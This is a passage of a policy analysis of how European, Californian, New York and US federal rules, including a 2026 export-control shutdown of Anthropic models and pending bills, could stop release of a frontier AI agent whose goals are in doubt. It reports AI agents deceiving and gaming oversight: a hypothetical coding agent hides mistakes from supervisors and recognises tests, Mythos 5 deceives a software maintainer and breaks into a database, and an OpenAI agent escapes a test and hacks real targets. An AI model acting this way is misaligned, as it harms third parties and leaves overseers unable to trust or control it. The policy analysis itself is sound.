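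The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as the coding agent. For these systems, the office can inspect premises, demand explanations and impose a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies, which for the invented company is up to about $2.7 million a day. The office can use these powers only to enforce duties that apply to the system, and most of the demanding ones are the high-risk duties that Europe has just delayed. A coding agent might never fall into a high-risk category.

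### California: publish and release

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and contrasts it with the stricter SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few specified ways, most of which concern weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. The last is evading the control of its developer or user.

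The California Legislature's *SB 53* places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The invented company has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases the agent's model, it has to publish a transparency report that includes a summary of its assessments. It must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

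The developer can publish the transparency report on the day of the release. The act sets no waiting period and gives no official the power to delay or forbid a release. The attorney general can seek a penalty afterwards.

SB 53 gives some legal force to a large developer's promises by requiring it to follow its own published framework. If the invented company's framework promised not to release a model while tests showed deception, releasing it anyway would be a violation. But the company could rewrite the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious legal department also has a reason to prefer a vague framework, because it is harder to break than a precise one.

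Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require that somebody has been harmed, and an analysis by the California Legislature shows that late amendments narrowed them to this. One category covers misalignment without requiring an injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, so it probably would not cover what the invented agent did.

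The 2026 incidents fit these categories badly. When Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project during the British test, it deceived the project's maintainer, not Anthropic, and no real-world harm resulted. On a plain reading, California's law would not have required a report. The European rules are more likely to cover such cases, since the Code, according to BCLP's summary, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Mythos 5's intrusion into a security company's database looks more like such a breach than its failed attack on the maintainer does. Even then, the report would come after the event and would not in itself suspend the model.

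A worried employee might alert the authorities sooner. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous internal reports. The protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so it would cover the researchers who doubt the agent's goals. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but legislators removed them, so the protection leaves out the outside testers who do some of this work. The attorney general can't use SB 53 to stop a release, even if a researcher reports the danger beforehand.

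### New York from January 2027

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, dropped the ban and brought the act into line with California's.

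*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a release in December 2026 would fall outside it. Once the Act is in force, the invented company could largely reuse its Californian documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

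New York's law is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that both this office and the attorney general can enforce parts of the law. The office has broad power to make rules, so it could add requirements. But the legislature removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and did not replace it with licensing (a requirement to get an authority's approval before release), and the office is unlikely to be able to impose either by rule. Congress could override both state laws.

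### The price of going ahead

If a regulator finds a violation after the company releases the agent, the maximum fine depends heavily on the jurisdiction. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, allows up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented company, 3 percent is $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, equal to about 26 minutes of the company's revenue. An earlier draft of the California law set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

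The contrast is greater for the largest developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. The European maximum would be about $12 billion, while Alphabet takes in $1 million in less than a minute and a half.

Whether a fine deters deployment also depends on what waiting would cost. Suppose the agent would earn the invented company $2 billion a year in profit, and resolving the doubt about the agent's goals would take three months. Waiting would then cost $500 million, which is less than a European fine of $600 million if the fine were certain. But if the company expected to pay either the full fine or nothing, and put the chance of the full fine below 83 percent, it would profit on average from going ahead. In California, no plausible number of violations would make waiting cheaper. An order to withdraw the agent could cost more than the European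 fine, because the company would lose its European sales for as long as the order lasted.

Besides any fine, a finding that a company broke a safety law would embarrass it in front of customers and investors, and lawyers could use its published framework against it. Those effects might cost the company more than $1 million, though nobody has measured them for these laws.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

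Supporters of disclosure expect companies to change their behaviour once they have to write down how they assess risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if enough developers adopt it. A company that has to analyse loss of control before each release will need staff and tests for it. Someone must sign the result, and false statements carry a penalty. The Commission reports that it has used its dialogues since 2025 to improve how developers assess and mitigate risk, but it gives no example of a release that changed as a result.

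Sceptics answer that these laws mostly collect documents that the companies would have produced anyway. The largest developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 existed, and the law largely lets them decide what the frameworks contain. On this view, the invented company would hire a few compliance lawyers, describe its doubts in careful language and release the agent on schedule.

Both sides can cite a dispute from early 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act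 autonomously over long periods, which it did not think this model could do.

Without SB 53, this dispute would have been about whether a company had kept its word. The law meant that an attorney general could take the matter to court, and the dispute concerned alignment safeguards rather than misuse. But the model was already on sale when the dispute began, and the company had written the contested sentence itself and could clarify it in its own favour.

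METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest another limit of publication. The published reports gave outsiders something to criticise, but METR thought less of the company's monitoring after seeing examples that the public version left out, so someone who read only that version would have been too reassured. California's transparency reports can have the same gap, because the state lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security. Anthropic gave METR the additional access voluntarily, whereas the Commission can now demand that kind of access from any developer whose model falls under the Act, and fine those that refuse.

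## When a government did stop a model: the United States in 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer in the world from its two newest models because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to restrict them. No official had publicly used the European or state laws to do anything comparable. The government acted under export-control law, which it had never before used to restrict access to an AI model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI.

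### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and related work, and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The order doesn't provide for any test of a model's goals.

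Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a very similar order because he worried it would stifle innovation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive change was to the early-access period, which had been 90 days in the earlier version.

The signed order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory requirement for "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". This means the section itself creates no such power, but it does not ban licensing. A later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law, which includes the Commerce Department's authority over exports.

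### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a capable model to the public. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards.

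The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop people using Fable 5 for hacking. Accounts of what followed differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

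Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It later reported that several less capable models, some from competitors, could produce the same results. Sacks had described the weakness as making a cyber weapon operable. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the facts were still unclear. The two sides have never publicly reconciled their accounts of how serious the problem was.

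Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. Its formal justification was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

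### Why an order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export certain goods, software and technology. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which is private and takes effect immediately. The government can do this without the public consultation that a new rule would normally require. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

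Export law also applies when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". For example, releasing the technology to a French engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to France. The rule does not apply to foreign nationals with permanent US residence.

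The June letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect at once, the only safe way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone. The government had not forbidden Americans to use them, and a company that checked nationality could have kept its American customers.

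The legal basis was doubtful because someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating such use as a release of technology is "a considerable stretch". BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. It also excludes compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, whereas the letter covered all foreigners.

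Commerce could answer that access does leak technology, because a competitor can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggested that particular outputs might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone develop cyberattack tools, but the letter restricted the models, not certain outputs. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still found the legal framework plausible on its face, though he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, which came afterwards, called the directive's backing "novel and uncertain".

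A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Anthropic objected in public but complied.

### How the models came back

On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had relied on, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the order, and who would decide.

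Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter that let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had committed in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

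Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter wrongly flags more harmless coding requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is unclear what standard the first set had failed.

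According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers use the word in a different sense. The government had dealt with what foreigners and criminals might do with the model, and nothing public suggests that it examined whether the model would pursue goals nobody intended.

Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Nineteen days of lost profit on the invented coding agent would come to about $104 million, roughly a hundred times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

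### GPT-5.6: a request in place of an order

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

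OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios went further and described the partners as government-approved. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

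CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that everyone would get access two days later. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had a green light from the government, and that Altman did not detail the changes the company had made during the talks. The delay between the limited preview and the public launch was 13 days.

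The White House rejected this description. An official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the launch that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". By the official's account, the tests and meetings were also voluntary.

This is probably right as a statement of law, since nobody has identified a statute that would have required OpenAI to wait. OpenAI had also been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. But OpenAI had just seen what could follow a refusal. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, was asked in Congress how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models",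 according to S&P Global (2026). His answer is difficult to reconcile with the claim that the decision rested entirely with the companies.

### The unpublished August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework on time, at the start of August, but did not publish it. Officials went over it with invited companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that other companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess at the details.

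Some details of the framework leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, only some employees could use it, and logs would record who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, so a review would usually begin late in development.

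The framework excludes open models (those whose weights anyone can download) and does not restrict them after release. It also depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), who added that China "doesn't care about that".

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case against the government's approach. It argues that the suspension, the staged launch and the secret framework together work like a licensing system, though none of them is a licence. Developers can't know the standard in advance, but they know that the government has shut down one company's models. The description seems fair for the weeks between 12 June and 9 July, when two developers in a row waited for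 officials before releasing or restoring a frontier model, but it is harder to establish whether it still fits.

### Releases since August

No further export control on a model is publicly known, nor is any further government request to limit a launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September but gave Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. Anthropic had already divided its models this way before the government intervened. Individuals and developers can buy its next general model, Fable 5.2, through Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page and the large cloud services. OpenAI offers both GPT-5.6 and the newer GPT-6 Astra in ordinary ChatGPT plans.

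These launches could mean that the government has gone back to letting companies decide the timing, that it reviewed each model privately and found nothing to object to, or that it asked for changes that neither side has disclosed. Anthropic promised in June to give officials early access to models that materially advance national security capabilities, so some private review is likely. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models it covered. Outsiders can't tell whether a secret review is working well or has lapsed.

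### How the order does on the four tests

The order's greatest strength was that it compelled the company. Anthropic thought the government was wrong and had hundreds of millions of users to lose, but it still withdrew the models the same evening. This is evidence against a strong version of the deployment premise, that commercial pressure would always overcome a government's doubts. But the order worked partly because Anthropic chose to comply. A company that cared less about good relations with Washington, or had more money at stake, might have gone to court over whether access counts as an export.

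The order was also quick, but it came three days after the launch. Government testers had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards beforehand, and the launch went ahead. A report from an outside company prompted the order. A three-day delay probably matters little when the worry is that hackers will gradually find new uses for a model, but it could matter a great deal if a system were waiting for its release to act on its own goals. The government made its request to OpenAI before the public launch, which is better timing, but did not back it with a formal order.

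The letter's coverage was poor. It applied to two models from one developer, although Anthropic's tests suggested that rival models could do the same things. It did not apply to Chinese developers, and the developer's American employees could still use the models inside the company. A rule against sending technology to foreigners is also an odd way to deal with a misaligned system, which would be just as dangerous if only Americans used it.

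The government issued the order because it feared misuse, not misalignment. Evidence of misalignment in Mythos 5 soon followed, both from UK AISI's July test and from the break-in that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, so the government's responses to the two concerns can be compared unusually directly. Lutnick had kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, but he is not known to have used it.

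DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agent that escaped its test and hacked a startup was a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same series that CAISI had tested before the launch. Two members of Congress responded with a bill to create a shutdown power, but OpenAI kept selling the model.

A more charitable explanation is that officials may have thought the versions on sale were adequately protected, since the July failures happened during tests, some with the usual safeguards switched off. Officials may also have raised the matter with the companies in private. But in June, a disputed way around one model's safeguards was enough to stop it worldwide, with no known harm. The agents in July acted against real targets without anyone asking them to, and no comparable restriction followed. On the public evidence, the government was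 much more willing to act on misuse than on misalignment.

A review based on cyber ability could still catch some dangerous systems by accident, since hacking is on Carlsmith's list of abilities. It would miss a system that was mediocre at hacking but exceptionally good at persuasion or scientific research.

### Objections from left and right

Critics complained most often about process. The company got no hearing, and officials published no criteria. Kessler confirmed to the House that there had been no interagency review and said none was required. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Senate Democrats called the administration's approach "unpredictable"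 (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

The secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the framework published. The biggest developers have read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

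Other critics worry about political favour. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the June order as proof that the department had been right to throw the company out. This doesn't show that Commerce acted out of spite, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same. But a government can use a power without published criteria to reward as well as punish. The centre imagines one political party getting early access to a new model before an election while its opponent doesn't, or a president holding back one company's model while letting a competitor his family has invested in release its own. The second case also matters for alignment, because a developer with political connections might be allowed to deploy a system whose alignment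 is in doubt.

Some of Trump's allies thought the policy was too restrictive. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic as a last resort, but two weeks later, after the request to OpenAI, he warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports. European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said that it strengthened the case for Europe to have its own AI.

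### The administration's defence

Officials argued that the danger was real and that they had dealt with it quickly. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a committee member pressed him on why BIS didn't write general rules, he said more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. A Commerce spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the department had worked for two weeks to protect security while keeping America in the lead on AI. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote soon after the order that the administration wanted the problem fixed and Fable back on general release as soon as possible. The government lifted the controls within three weeks.

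The defence is partly right. A regulator that had to consult the public and several departments could not have acted on a Friday evening, and secrecy about hacking methods is reasonable. Officials also need some discretion when models change every few months. But they could still publish their general criteria and give companies a clear way to appeal.

### Anthropic's case for a statute

Anthropic does not object in principle to the government having the power to block models. A few days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block or deter deployment of a model that third-party assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that if the government withdrew every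 model with a comparable weakness, new frontier releases would essentially stop.

The company would benefit from a standard that its own model would have passed. But Rozenshtein, who has no such stake, also concluded that Congress would need to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the federal government is to switch models on and off.

For doubts about alignment, much would depend on what "grounded in technical facts" means in practice. In June, Commerce was able to act without first proving anything to a court. If a new law put the burden of proof on officials, they could probably meet it for a broken safeguard, which testers can reproduce, but much less easily for a doubt about a model's goals. The law could instead put the burden on the developer, as Carlsmith proposes, or let officials briefly suspend a model while a court or an independent panel reviewed the case. The Center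 for American Progress favours such a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

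## Political support for binding rules from 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed the kind of statute that Anthropic asked for, although several bills would let officials block a model. The idea of such a law was taken seriously in 2023 but had almost no support in Washington by 2025. It regained support in 2026, first because a model was exceptionally good at hacking, and then because agents hacked real targets without being asked.

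### Licensing and reporting in 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses OpenAI's support for licensing alongside the EU's rush that year to cover generative models in its AI Act.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department and hand over the results of safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supply. The order gave nobody the power to stop a model's release.

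Two days later the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a declaration there. It warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether through deliberate misuse or through problems of control and alignment, but it committed no government to any particular rule. So even at the height of early support, governments had agreed to reporting and further talks, and a developer could still release a model whose alignment was in doubt.

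### California's veto

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, went further. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers could not have released such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut their models down. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic wrote after late amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

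Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, so it would miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous, and that it might therefore give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it was too strict on large models doing harmless tasks, because it ignored where a model was used. He agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

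The first objection is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it probably wasn't the deciding reason. Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also starts at 10^26 operations. The main difference is that SB 53 has no ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York dropped the same ban from its RAISE Act before the bill became law. In both states, the governor accepted a frontier AI law only without the clause that could have stopped a deployment.

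### The retreat of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report large training runs. His administration spent much of the year dismantling the rest of Biden's AI safety policy, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. For instance, it renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI.

The next fight was over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The vote showed that senators were unwilling to override state laws when the ban offered almost nothing in exchange. But many of the objections were about child safety, musicians' control over their own voices and likenesses, and states' rights, so the vote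 doesn't show that senators wanted to restrain frontier models.

Trump tried again to block state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over those laws, threatened to withhold some broadband money, and asked for a bill to preempt them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's AI law took effect three weeks later.

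### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed officials who had spent months dismissing such concerns. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that senior officials even considered requiring approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. The June executive order and the shutdown of Fable 5 followed. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that Mythos's cyber capabilities had persuaded her to co-sponsor a federal bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had long wanted to preempt state laws.

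The debate was about misuse until July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, which made alignment an issue too. Days later, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (The Framework, 2026). The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

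By September the alarm had spread, and Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for mandatory standards set by the government rather than the companies, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers. Its signers ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

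Meanwhile, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would have required companies to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block certain releases, which companies could challenge in federal court. It would also have overridden state AI laws. The commerce secretary might have been able to ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would have shifted part of the burden of proof onto the developer.

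None of it reached a vote before the November elections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Semafor reported that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Democrats then won, and will take back Congress in January. That helps the bills' mostly Democratic sponsors, but Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in early January lapses and has to be reintroduced.

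### What voters want and what donors pay for

Polls have shown public support for regulation throughout this period. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer such rules. The question is a good one because it includes the drawback of slower development, though it doesn't separate safety from data security.

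The wording of a poll can change its result a great deal, as two polls on SB 1047 showed. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. Seventy percent were in favour and 13 percent against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told its respondents about a new state agency, fines of potentially tens of millions of dollars on small startups that disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and jobs leaving California. Twenty-eight percent were in favour and 46 percent against. Most respondents had presumably never thought about the bill and were reacting to the description they had just read.

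A more recent poll for *Transformer*, a newsletter on AI policy, found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But voters can easily tell a pollster this without feeling strongly about it, and a legislator who ignores their view may lose no votes unless they care about a slowdown more than about prices or health care.

Most campaign money has gone towards opposing binding rules. The political fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund supports a single national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates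 who favour AI safeguards.

The industry therefore does not lobby as one group, and its members' positions change. By late 2026 Brockman had joined Altman in calling for standards to keep people in control of AI. The effect of the money is hard to judge, because a fund this large can make legislators cautious without spending anything in their districts.

### The three bills of December 2026

In early December, two new proposals joined a revised version of Trahan's bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for *Transformer*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, even though the White House was organising lawsuits against those laws a year earlier.

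| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model must do before release | Meet safety standards that the government sets | Obtain approval | Meet no binding federal standard |
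| How officials can block it | The commerce secretary can refuse a release or issue an emergency order | Officials can withhold approval | In the July version, the commerce secretary can issue an emergency order |
| Internal use | Evaluators test before internal deployment too | Approval applies to release | In the July version, emergency orders can reach internal use |
| Is a doubt about alignment enough? | Possibly for a refusal, probably not for an emergency order | Possibly, depending on the criteria for approval | Probably not |

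The row on alignment involves some inference, as the example of the hypothetical coding agent shows. That agent sometimes hid its mistakes from supervisors, often recognised when it was being tested, and had harmed nobody.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the commerce secretary would have needed a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk to stop a deployment, with the burden of proof on the government. A few hidden mistakes in a simulation would not have met that standard. The bill would also have required developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was harmed. The same rule would have applied to a model's deception of its own developer, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. The government could therefore have learned quickly of doubts about a model's alignment, but nothing in the bill obliged the secretary to act on them.

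Under MONITOR, by contrast, an agent stays off the market until officials approve it, so undecided officials can block it by withholding approval. Whether they would depends on the approval criteria. If these cover only hacking and biological weapons, an agent with doubtful goals but modest abilities in both will pass. *Transformer* describes the bill as effectively writing the Trump administration's current approach into law, and that approach has so far focused on cyber risks.

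Of the three, SAFE comes closest to restricting an agent because its alignment is in doubt, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Government staff would test the agent before the company's engineers started using it, which would matter a great deal if the agent could do damage from inside the laboratory. If the government's standards required good evidence of alignment, a company without that evidence could not put the agent on the market. The draft also lets CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. But the draft leaves the standards for officials to write, and a standard on alignment would have to rely on the same tests that models have learned to recognise.

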